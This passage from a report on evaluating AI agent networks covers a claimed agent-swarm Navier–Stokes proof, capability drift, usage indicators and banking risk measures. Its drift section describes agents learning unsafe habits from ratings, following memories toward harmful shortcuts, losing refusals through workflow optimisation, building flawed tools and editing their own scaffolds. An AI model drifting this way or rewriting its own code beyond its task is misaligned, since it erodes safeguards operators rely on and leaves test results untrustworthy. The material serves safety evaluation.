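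Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite an outside guess that OpenAI spent about $1 million on computing, so these four runs might cost a few million dollars. One run of each arrangement wouldn't separate ability from luck, and the agents would have to work without access to the published proof. OpenAI says the same model has resolved more than 100 other open problems, and testing different arrangements on many such problems would give better evidence.

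Until someone runs such comparisons, nobody can say whether the group has an ability that its members lack, whether it needed 10,000 agents, or whether it could have succeeded without its human guides. Its reliability is also unknown. The patchwork AGI criterion concerns what a network can do routinely, but OpenAI set agents to work on all the open prize problems and announced a solution to only one.

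Some of the credit may belong to people outside OpenAI. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a strategy for producing breakdowns with a rough outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with Claude and Codex for about a year and extended the strategy to smooth forces. In mid-August they proved breakdowns for two related systems of equations, and as far as anyone has reported, they did so without a swarm of thousands of agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that both their team and OpenAI's relied heavily on the earlier strategy.

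Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of his team's progress. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule this out.

A much smaller network has also produced an important result with less guidance. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a particular function, and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens, roughly 4,000 times fewer than the Navier–Stokes group. It raised the share of zeros known to lie where the hypothesis predicts from about 42% to more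 than 66%, but didn't prove the hypothesis. The two problems are too different for this to show that the larger group was unnecessary.

### Is the proof correct?

The main evidence for the Navier–Stokes proof is that it passed Lean's checks. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and people still have to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that OpenAI's theorem addresses only the versions with an outside force, and that no refereed independent verification existed as of September 12. Later that month, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, outside mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page written proof.

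A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a simple theorem with a faulty proof and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The model returned a correct proof that used a different factorisation. They then found differences between OpenAI's own written proof and its Lean code. In one step, the written proof uses four more derivatives of a function than the result requires, while the Lean code uses five, which gives a weaker estimate. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

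If the swarm's written argument contained a gap and GPT-6 Astra filled it while translating the argument into Lean, some of the credit for the verified proof belongs to that model. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the Lean check can't rule it out.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a separate paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force, which is the version most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. When Hindustan Times covered the paper, outsiders had not yet reported checking it. It doesn't affect whether OpenAI's proof is right.

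The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's evaluation process as deliberately unhurried. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled and announced no decision. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

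## How does capability change after a system has been tested?

A test measures a network as it was on the day of the test. The network's models usually stay the same until a developer releases new ones, but in the meantime its agents may save notes, write reusable instructions, gain tools, rewrite their own software and start working with new partners. Capability drift is a change in what a deployed system can do that happens without retraining its model. Researchers have measured large gains from some of its causes and almost none from others, and a few studies have found that these causes can also make agents less safe.

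### What can change without a release

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that learn from their own work, describe an agent at step $t$ by four components:

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\Theta_t, \mathcal{M}_t, \mathcal{T}_t, \mathcal{W}_t).$$

Here $\Theta_t$ is the model, $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the memory, $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the set of tools and skills, and $\mathcal{W}_t$ is the workflow, including the rules for passing work between agents. Tools, skills and workflow are parts of the scaffold. A network also depends on its peers, the outside agents its members can call. Only a change to the model requires training.

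The other components can change after every job. The agent gets feedback, such as a passed test or a customer's rating, and proposes changes, such as a note to save. A selection rule picks one of them or none. The system stores any chosen change, and the next job starts from $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$. Chen and colleagues warn that one success shows only that a change was useful in that case. The change may be unsafe when the agent reuses it elsewhere.

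### Stored experience

Suppose the clinic network takes six hours to discover why appointment reminders are failing, because the cause is an odd setting at the phone company. The coder saves a note about it. The next time reminders fail, the agents find the note and fix the problem in 30 minutes. If evaluators allow two hours per task, the network fails this task with an empty memory and passes it with the note.

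Notes can also become outdated. If the phone company changes the setting, agents who follow the note will look in the wrong place, and they may lose more time than if they had never saved it.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with high ratings.

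In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote memories of past successes that pointed towards a harmful shortcut in each of 40 cases. Leading models took the shortcut 71.8% of the time on average, but never without the memories. The researchers designed these cases to tempt the models, so ordinary memories would probably do less harm.

Two experiments tested whether agents became more willing to write harmful code. In one, an agent stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. In the other, a program searched for the workflow that scored best on programming tasks. Neither process involved harmful material.

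| What changed | Harmful requests refused before | After | After adding a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Optimised workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The optimised workflow makes three separate attempts, and a final step selects one. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time and the final step always selects an answer over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, or $0.363^3$ = 4.8% of the time. This is close to the measured 5.6%, although attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to choose more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful.

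A lower refusal rate doesn't make an agent more capable. Company evaluators often test versions of a model that almost never refuse, so a drop in refusals might not change their capability results. But if an operator relies on refusals as a safeguard, that safeguard can weaken while the agents do routine work.

### Skills that agents reuse

Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, popularised skill libraries in 2023. When it completed a task, it saved the program it had written along with a description. For a new task, it searched the library for similar descriptions and used the stored programs to build new ones.

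Skills are now usually folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills that experts had selected. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On seven cybersecurity tasks, it rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. In earlier results from the same benchmark, reported in *SoK* (2026), the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7% of tasks with skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 passed 22.0% without them. A regulator that tested only the largest models could therefore miss a smaller model with a good library of skills.

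The average gain probably overstates what a typical skill does, because the benchmark excludes tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Skills still worsened results on 13 of the remaining 87 tasks. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes a test of 49 public software skills on about 565 tasks, in which the average gain was only 1.2%. Thirty-nine of the skills didn't help, and three lowered the pass rate.

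Skills that agents write for themselves have mixed results. When Li, Liu and colleagues asked agents to write skills before attempting each task, the agents' pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than those of agents with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and others followed wrong advice. However, a study summarised in *Dynamic Agent Skills* found that skills extracted from agents' experience help on average, although they can hurt performance on other tasks. This may be because those agents had already done some work to learn from, as agents in a network in use would have.

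Most of this evidence comes from agents that start with an empty memory and skills chosen for the task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes to test agents that choose from a full library of installed skills, with memory on and off, but no results have been published yet.

### New tools

Adding one tool to a library of 100 creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples of tools. Most of these combinations are harmless. But if an agent can already read private data and browse the web, a tool for sending email completes the lethal trifecta. Operators who keep a map of abilities like Spera's can recalculate what the network can reach after each addition, if the map includes the relevant rule.

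Agents also make their own tools. Shao and colleagues gave agents two similar tasks in each of 25 cases. In one case, the agent had to unpack an ordinary file archive, and might build a tool to do it, before unpacking a second archive that might be rigged to write files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In slightly over half of these failures the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The results don't show how often the same models would have made such mistakes if they had written new code each time. But a flawed tool in a shared library can repeat the same mistake in every later job that uses it.

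### Agents that edit their own scaffolds

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on self-editing. It started with one coding agent that had two tools, for running commands and editing files. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, and that agent read the records of its own test runs, proposed an improvement and changed its own code. The system tested the new version and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. When picking agents, the system favoured those with high scores and few descendants, but it could choose any agent in the archive, so a low-scoring version could still lead to a better one.

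The agents' score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. They gave themselves more precise editing tools, and learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Two comparison systems did worse, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that kept only the latest version.

A better first test would have revealed some of this gain. The starting agent was deliberately simple, and the final one only matched the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked. Repeated testing on the same tasks also inflated some scores. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark that covers several programming languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set.

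The evolved scaffold also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one, although the search had used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An evaluator using only the starting scaffold would have concluded that the newer model was no better than the old one.

A run of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* takes about two weeks and costs a lot, so a network is unlikely to go through this process by accident. Some other systems change more of themselves, or do it faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the procedure that chooses which agents to develop. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems called Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit their own procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and changes its tools while it works, so a test result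 could be out of date before the agent finishes its next job.

### Skills and tools from other owners

Networks can also change when strangers publish new skills. Li, Liu and colleagues counted 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and about 2 million later that year. The later total includes duplicates across sources, and some of the growth may come from a wider search. Even so, people and agents published more than 33,000 skills on a single day in April.

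Suppose 500 companies use the same public skill for checking invoices, and its author adds a script that can also make payments. If their software installs updates automatically, all 500 networks could gain a new ability overnight, even though no operator has released anything. The effect would differ between networks, because only some have access to a bank account.

Agents are poor at rejecting malicious code when they add new tools. Shao and colleagues hid harmful code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. Even the most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. When told to check for safety first, it still refused only 69.0% of the time.

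One agent with skills can do the work of a whole team. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, replaced teams of three or four agents with one agent that had a skill for each role. The single agent scored 92% on arithmetic problems, against 94% for the team, and 88% on multi-step questions, against 84% for the team. It used about half as many tokens. A third test, on programming, checked only whether the code was syntactically valid. The method works only if the agents all use the same model and have no private information. Where it works, writing down a group's methods can remove the group's advantage over its members.

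### Libraries that grow too large

The same paper found that a model becomes worse at choosing the right skill as its library grows. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, and about 20% of the time with 200. Leaving aside a separate penalty for similar skills, the proposed formula for accuracy with $n$ skills is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1+(n/\kappa)^{\gamma}}.$$

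Here $\alpha$, about 0.97, is the accuracy with a small library, and $\kappa$, estimated at 84 and 92 skills, is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of $\alpha$. The exponent $\gamma$, about 1.6 to 1.7, sets how steep the decline is. The fitted curve is smooth and accuracy falls steadily after about 30 skills, so an operator would have some warning, although Li calls the decline a phase transition.

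Similar skills cause much of the difficulty in choosing the right one. With 20 clearly different skills, the models always chose correctly. When Li replaced half of them with near-duplicates, such as one skill for sums and another for averages, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points.

Sorting skills into groups helps models choose the right one. With 60 or more skills, choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from 63% to 72%. Li tested only whether old models chose the right skill from a set of invented ones, and newer models may handle much larger libraries. Search methods also keep improving. *Group of Skills* (2026) reports gains of 6.7 to 14.6 points over an earlier method across six models, although agents took longer to finish.

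A crowded skill library can lead evaluators to underestimate what a network can do. If a network has 200 skills but usually picks the wrong one, it may do badly on a test. A better search method could then make many of those skills usable at once, with no change to the models or the library.

### How long a test result stays valid

A test result's age is a poor guide to whether it still holds, because a network that does a thousand jobs in a day has more chances to change than one that does ten in a year. The type of change also matters. When Shao and colleagues let small models retrain themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, so regular tests could have shown a trend. The customer-service agent changed abruptly after one refund, with no sign of the change in its earlier results.

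Evaluators can freeze a copy of the network, including its memory and skills, or keep testing the live system. With a frozen copy, they can test thoroughly, repeat tests and investigate unexpected results, but the live network keeps changing in the meantime. Continuous testing tracks those changes, but each round has to be short, so it can easily miss rare misbehavior. If an agent misbehaves on 30% of queries, ten queries have a 97% chance of exposing it. If it misbehaves on 1%, ten queries have only a 10% chance, and evaluators need about 300 for a 95% chance. Agents in a live test may also save the questions and their answers, which can contaminate the results.

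Evaluators can avoid that contamination by regularly copying the live network, running a short test on the copy and then deleting it. If the score moves, they can run the full test on the same copy. The size of the retest should depend on what changed:

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Notes and skills accumulate | A short test on a copy after a fixed number of jobs |
| The network gains a tool, permission or outside skill | A fresh calculation of what it can reach, then tests of any new harmful combination |
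| The operator changes the model, orchestrator, workflow or skill search | The full group test |
| An outside agent starts doing regular work | The full group test, with that agent included |

Repairs need retesting as well. If the customer-service agent has already written a skill based on its memory of the refund, the bad habit may return even after the operator deletes that memory. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again.

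### Published rules for retesting

Anthropic's experience with its own models shows how hard it is to choose a retest interval. Its first published policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round three days late because its teams were improving how they elicited the models' capabilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The longer interval probably makes each test better, but it also lets changes go unnoticed for twice as long.

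Anthropic has also tied retests to events. Its 2025 policy required a follow-up capability assessment when it moved a model to stronger safeguards, to check that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Since February 2026, its policy has centred on Risk Reports, which it says describe its models' safety at the time of publication. In May it revised how it updates risk assessments of individual models between reports.

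These rules apply to a developer's models and safeguards, so a customer's network could acquire hundreds of skills without triggering a retest. Some evaluators have started to test for drift. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares how often attacks succeed against agents before and after the agents build up memories, and tests what happens when agents create and reuse tools.

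## What can economic and usage data reveal?

Retesting a network requires a copy of it, and nobody can copy an open ecosystem of agents with many owners. An alternative is to track which tasks people pay agents to do and which they trust agents to do unsupervised. If a thousand small firms let agents keep their accounts for a year and auditors find few errors, those agents can keep accounts, even though nobody designed a test for it. Because such data come from systems in use, they also reflect changes in memory, tools and partners.

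The available indicators measure how much work AI can complete, how much people delegate to it, and how widely they use it. Almost none of them distinguish a network of agents from many separate agents.

### Work that AI can complete

Some indicators are tests built from paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, uses tasks drawn from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The paper reports that the best models were approaching the experts' quality and improving roughly linearly over time. More reasoning effort, context and scaffolding all raised the scores.

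OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, an average of five per occupation, along with an automated grading service. Anyone could give the same tasks to one agent and to a group with the same budget, and measure how much better the group does across many kinds of office work. The result for a single occupation would mean little, because with five tasks, each one moves the score by 20 percentage points. Published tasks may also enter the training data of later models.

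*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of them acceptably. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is useful mainly as a baseline.

High scores on such tests don't mean that people use the models for that work. OpenAI's December 2026 study *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared GPT-5.6's improvement over GPT-5.5 on GDPval with the growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's strongest models. Across 19 types of department, the correlation was 0.34, so the improvement accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth. Nineteen unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong about 15% of the time. OpenAI suggests that benchmarks may be useful for forecasting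 usage, but this result is weak evidence for that.

Developers can also study real conversations with their models. The January 2026 report of the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic analyses how people use Claude, estimates the share of each occupation that Claude can perform. It weights each task by its importance to the job and by Claude's success rate. If people used Claude for tasks that make up 60% of a job and Claude succeeded half the time, the estimate would be 30%. Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer. The method covers only Anthropic's customers, so it would miss a network that combines models from several companies.

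### Work that people delegate

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and engineering Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

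Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work (rated AL4) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. If the rater wrongly moved one in ten AL3 jobs up to AL4, the true August share would be about 19%. An error that large would probably have shown up in February too. Even if only half the work was at AL3 then and none at AL4, the February reading would have been 5%. A change in the rater between the two months would be harder to notice. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

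The index has a more basic limitation for detecting networks, because its scale describes only the person's role. One agent that completes a job from a short prompt and a hundred agents that divide the job among themselves both count as AL4, so the index might not change even if Anthropic replaced all its single agents with swarms.

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gave the agents' success rates when they worked on their own.

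| Human time the task would take | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models, so their average success rate depends on which tasks people delegate. If 20% of the tasks were monitoring and 80% were coding, the agents would succeed 36% of the time. With 60% monitoring and 40% coding, they would succeed 57% of the time without having improved. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the tasks they delegate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

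The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If an automated classifier could judge only 60 of 100 tasks and counted 30 of those as successes, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Agents' running time is easier to measure but less informative. In an internal study published in October 2026, Anthropic found that its agents' working hours had passed those of its staff in March. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An agent in a ten-hour session might therefore work for only two hours, so session length is a poor measure of unsupervised work. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing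 and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

Asking employees how much AI helps them is even less reliable. In May 2026, METR reviewed the staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

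### How widely agents spread

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed usage of OpenAI's Codex. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% used skills. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This counts requests, whether or not Codex completed them.

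Businesses are also moving their work to stronger models. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests per active business user grew 3.5-fold for OpenAI's strongest models, but only 1.4-fold overall.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code makes 2.6 million changes a week to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That is 4.5% of all public changes. These counts exclude private code, which probably includes most of what companies write.

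Surveys reach firms that don't publish anything. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. A firm with one customer-service agent and a firm with 500 connected agents could give the same answer to either survey.

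Tokens and traffic are easy to count but hard to interpret. Total usage can double with no gain in ability, as in Ord's example of a four-agent swarm. Traffic can be mostly waste, as when Anthropic's agents flooded a job system with requests. Counts of the servers that offer tools to agents could be misleading, as Moltbook's count of registered agents was, because many of the servers may have few users.

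| Indicator | Publisher | Delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of work on GDPval | OpenAI | Until someone tests a new model | Whether anyone relies on the work |
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic | Weeks | How many agents did the work |
| Success on delegated research tasks | OpenAI | About a month | Tasks with uncertain outcomes |
| Codex use | OpenAI | Irregular | Whether the agents exchanged anything |
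| Coding agents' changes to public projects | Analysts of GitHub data | Days, in principle | Private code and the quality of the changes |
| Firms using AI | US Census Bureau | Weeks | How heavily each firm uses it |
| Large firms scaling up agents | McKinsey | Up to a year | Whether the agents work together |

### More activity, a little more output

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Anyone who measured capability by coding activity would have overestimated the gain several times over.

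Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, offers an explanation. If a share $a$ of a job becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

times as fast. An increase of 180% makes $s = 2.8$. If coding were 36% of the work of producing a release, the whole job would become 1.3 times as fast, which matches the 30% increase. Making coding infinitely fast would then raise output by only 56%. The other 64% of the work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code, would set the limit. Anthropic has seen this effect itself, since human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

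OpenAI's own figures show a similar gap. The time its agents worked each day rose about 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. Its version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of the agents' work may improve only later models, and the two estimates come from different versions of the index. The growth in OpenAI's computing power also makes it difficult to isolate what the agents contributed, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out.

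METR found a much larger effect at Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, it had access to information about training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated the company's progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and credited about 80% of the improvement to AI use. In informal Slack polls, some employees had said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

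METR's estimate is just below double, which matters because a doubling of the rate of AI progress could meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The interval extends well above and below double. The result may depend on the baseline, because METR says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also says that the benchmark index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

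METR's study comes closest to measuring collective capability with this kind of data, because it covers what a whole organisation achieves, whoever does the work. But the organisation includes Anthropic's staff, who mostly use the models as assistants, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the gain came from agents working together.

### The productivity J-curve

Economic data can also lag behind what agents can do. Tomašev and colleagues cite the productivity J-curve, a pattern that economists have described for earlier technologies such as electricity and computers. When a firm adopts one, it has to spend time retraining people and redesigning its work. Statisticians count that time as an input but don't count most of what it creates, such as better procedures, as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, and a graph of it looks like a J.

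An invented accounting firm with 100 employees illustrates the effect. It buys a capable network of agents at the start of the first year, and the agents' abilities never change. The firm moves 15 people from client work to reorganising the business, and later moves them back.

| | People serving clients | Revenue per person serving clients | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
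| First year | 85 | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| Second year | 90 | $115,000 | $103,500 |
| Third year | 100 | $130,000 | $130,000 |

Someone who looked only at revenue per employee would conclude that the agents were harmful in the first year, nearly useless in the second and very good in the third. Revenue per employee reflects the agents' ability about two years after they gain it.

The J-curve makes weak results hard to interpret. According to McKinsey, the share of large companies scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40%, but the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This could be because the agents don't work very well, or because they are capable but firms haven't reorganised. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare firms that have reorganised with firms that haven't. Anthropic did something like this in interviews with 58 of its customers,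 from dentists' offices to hedge funds. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026) describes a chart that plots the business value of each use of AI against how much the firm had to change. However, customers who agree to be interviewed by their AI supplier are probably more satisfied than most.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that if common standards cut the cost of connecting agents to almost nothing, firms might adopt agents so quickly that the agent economy becomes complex before anyone has built the safety infrastructure for it. Productivity statistics would then be a particularly poor warning, because many firms would still be in the productivity dip. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a business before using a network, so dangerous uses could come well before any rise in productivity.

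### Which indicator could single out a network?

The most relevant published figures are counts of agents running at the same time. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. But agents working on unrelated jobs don't form a network, and only a small minority of the agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test used the message board. Even when agents cooperate, their number overstates what they can achieve because, as Clark notes, swarms have diminishing returns.

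Payments between agents with different owners would be better evidence. If one agent repeatedly buys another's service, the buyer's owner presumably considers it worth the price, and each payment is a record of a link between the two agents. The number of payments matters as well as their value. If agents sell a million jobs at 10 cents each one year and five million at 1 cent the next, the value of the trade halves while the amount of work grows fivefold. Owners could inflate the figures by having their own agents pay one another in circles. Payment data would also miss networks inside a single company, where agents have no reason to charge each other.

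Tomašev and colleagues propose several signals for an agent market whose operator records everything. These include rapid growth in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools or new agents. A sudden change could automatically trigger higher transaction costs, limits on the speed of particular agents or a pause in all non-essential activity. The researchers don't say how large a change should trigger a response, and normal levels would be hard to establish while the market was growing quickly. Nobody appears to publish these figures, or a regular count of payments between agents, for the agents people use today.

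Another candidate is the number of tasks that agents finish without human help. OpenAI publishes success rates for such tasks but doesn't appear to separate single agents from groups. Using records it probably already has, it could report success rates and costs separately for agents that exchanged messages and agents that didn't. People may give harder tasks to groups, so OpenAI would have to compare tasks of similar difficulty or randomly assign some tasks to groups and others to single agents. A rising success rate for groups on tasks that single agents keep failing would be the most direct sign of a surplus that usage data could provide.

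For now, developers decide what to publish. Anthropic has invited other developers to release figures like its automation index, and OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies" and calls for systematic collection. These proposals mainly concern AI research inside the companies, so they would not cover a network that customers assemble from several companies' agents.

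Usage data are also better suited to judging generality than danger. A general network would probably attract paying customers in many occupations. A network that could break into hospitals might have only one user, who would not answer surveys, and its token use could look like a busy software team's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face earned no money, and OpenAI's usage statistics would have counted their work as agent runtime.

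## Can measures of systemic risk in banking be adapted to agent networks?

Usage data show how much work agents do, but little about how much they depend on one another. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, bank supervisors similarly examined banks mostly one at a time, and missed dangers from the links between banks and from bets that many banks shared. Economists have since developed measures of *systemic risk*, the risk that trouble at one or a few firms will destabilise the whole financial system. Adapted to agents, these measures could help show how failures and attacks would spread, but they are less useful for judging what a network can do.

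### What checks on single banks missed

Banks commonly measure their own risk with *value at risk* (VaR). A bank whose weekly VaR is 12% at the 99% level loses more than 12% of its value in only one week out of a hundred. VaR doesn't measure what happens to other banks in that week. *CoVaR* (Adrian and Brunnermeier, 2011) describes how distress in the financial crisis spread from structured investment vehicles (funds that borrowed short-term to buy longer-term assets) to ordinary banks and then to investment banks.

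Gharbawi's post *The gathering swarm*, on the Bank of England's staff blog, compares networks of AI agents with the 2008 collapse. His argument resembles the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and he adds that supervisors may need new ways to assess risks from interactions between agents. The post gives his own view and doesn't propose a measure of these risks.

Few people have tried to adapt the banking measures to agents. The agent versions described here are illustrations unless a named source proposes them.

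### CoVaR

CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system when one bank is in a particular state. Adrian and Brunnermeier's main measure, ΔCoVaR, compares a bank in distress with the same bank in a typical week:

$$\Delta\text{CoVaR}_i = \text{VaR}(\text{system} \mid i \text{ in distress}) - \text{VaR}(\text{system} \mid i \text{ typical}).$$

Distress here means a loss equal to the bank's own VaR. If the system's VaR is 10% when the bank is in distress and 6% in a typical week, the bank's ΔCoVaR is four percentage points.

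Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate a bank's ΔCoVaR from weekly share prices. Their regression measures how much the system's worst losses grow with each extra percentage point the bank loses. If those losses grow by 0.4 points, and the bank loses 10% in distress and nothing in a typical week, its ΔCoVaR is 0.4 × 10, or four points.

ΔCoVaR is directional. A venture capital firm may lose heavily whenever the financial system is in distress, while its own losses hardly affect anyone else. Its ΔCoVaR is therefore low, even though its exposure to the system is high.

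For agents, an evaluator could replace the bank's distress with an upgrade and the system's losses with the network's success:

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{network succeeds} \mid i \text{ upgraded}) - P(\text{network succeeds} \mid i \text{ unchanged}).$$

Suppose the clinic network solves 60 of 100 tasks. Putting a stronger model in the planner raises that to 75, while putting it in the coder raises it only to 64. The planner limits the network more than the coder does, so the operator should expect a jump in performance when a model that plans better comes out.

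Adrian and Brunnermeier compare banks using events that are equally likely for each bank. A fixed loss would be a more extreme event for a cautious bank, which could make that bank look more dangerous. Evaluators should likewise give every agent the same upgrade, because improving each agent until it passed 90% of its own tests would give the weakest agents the biggest upgrades.

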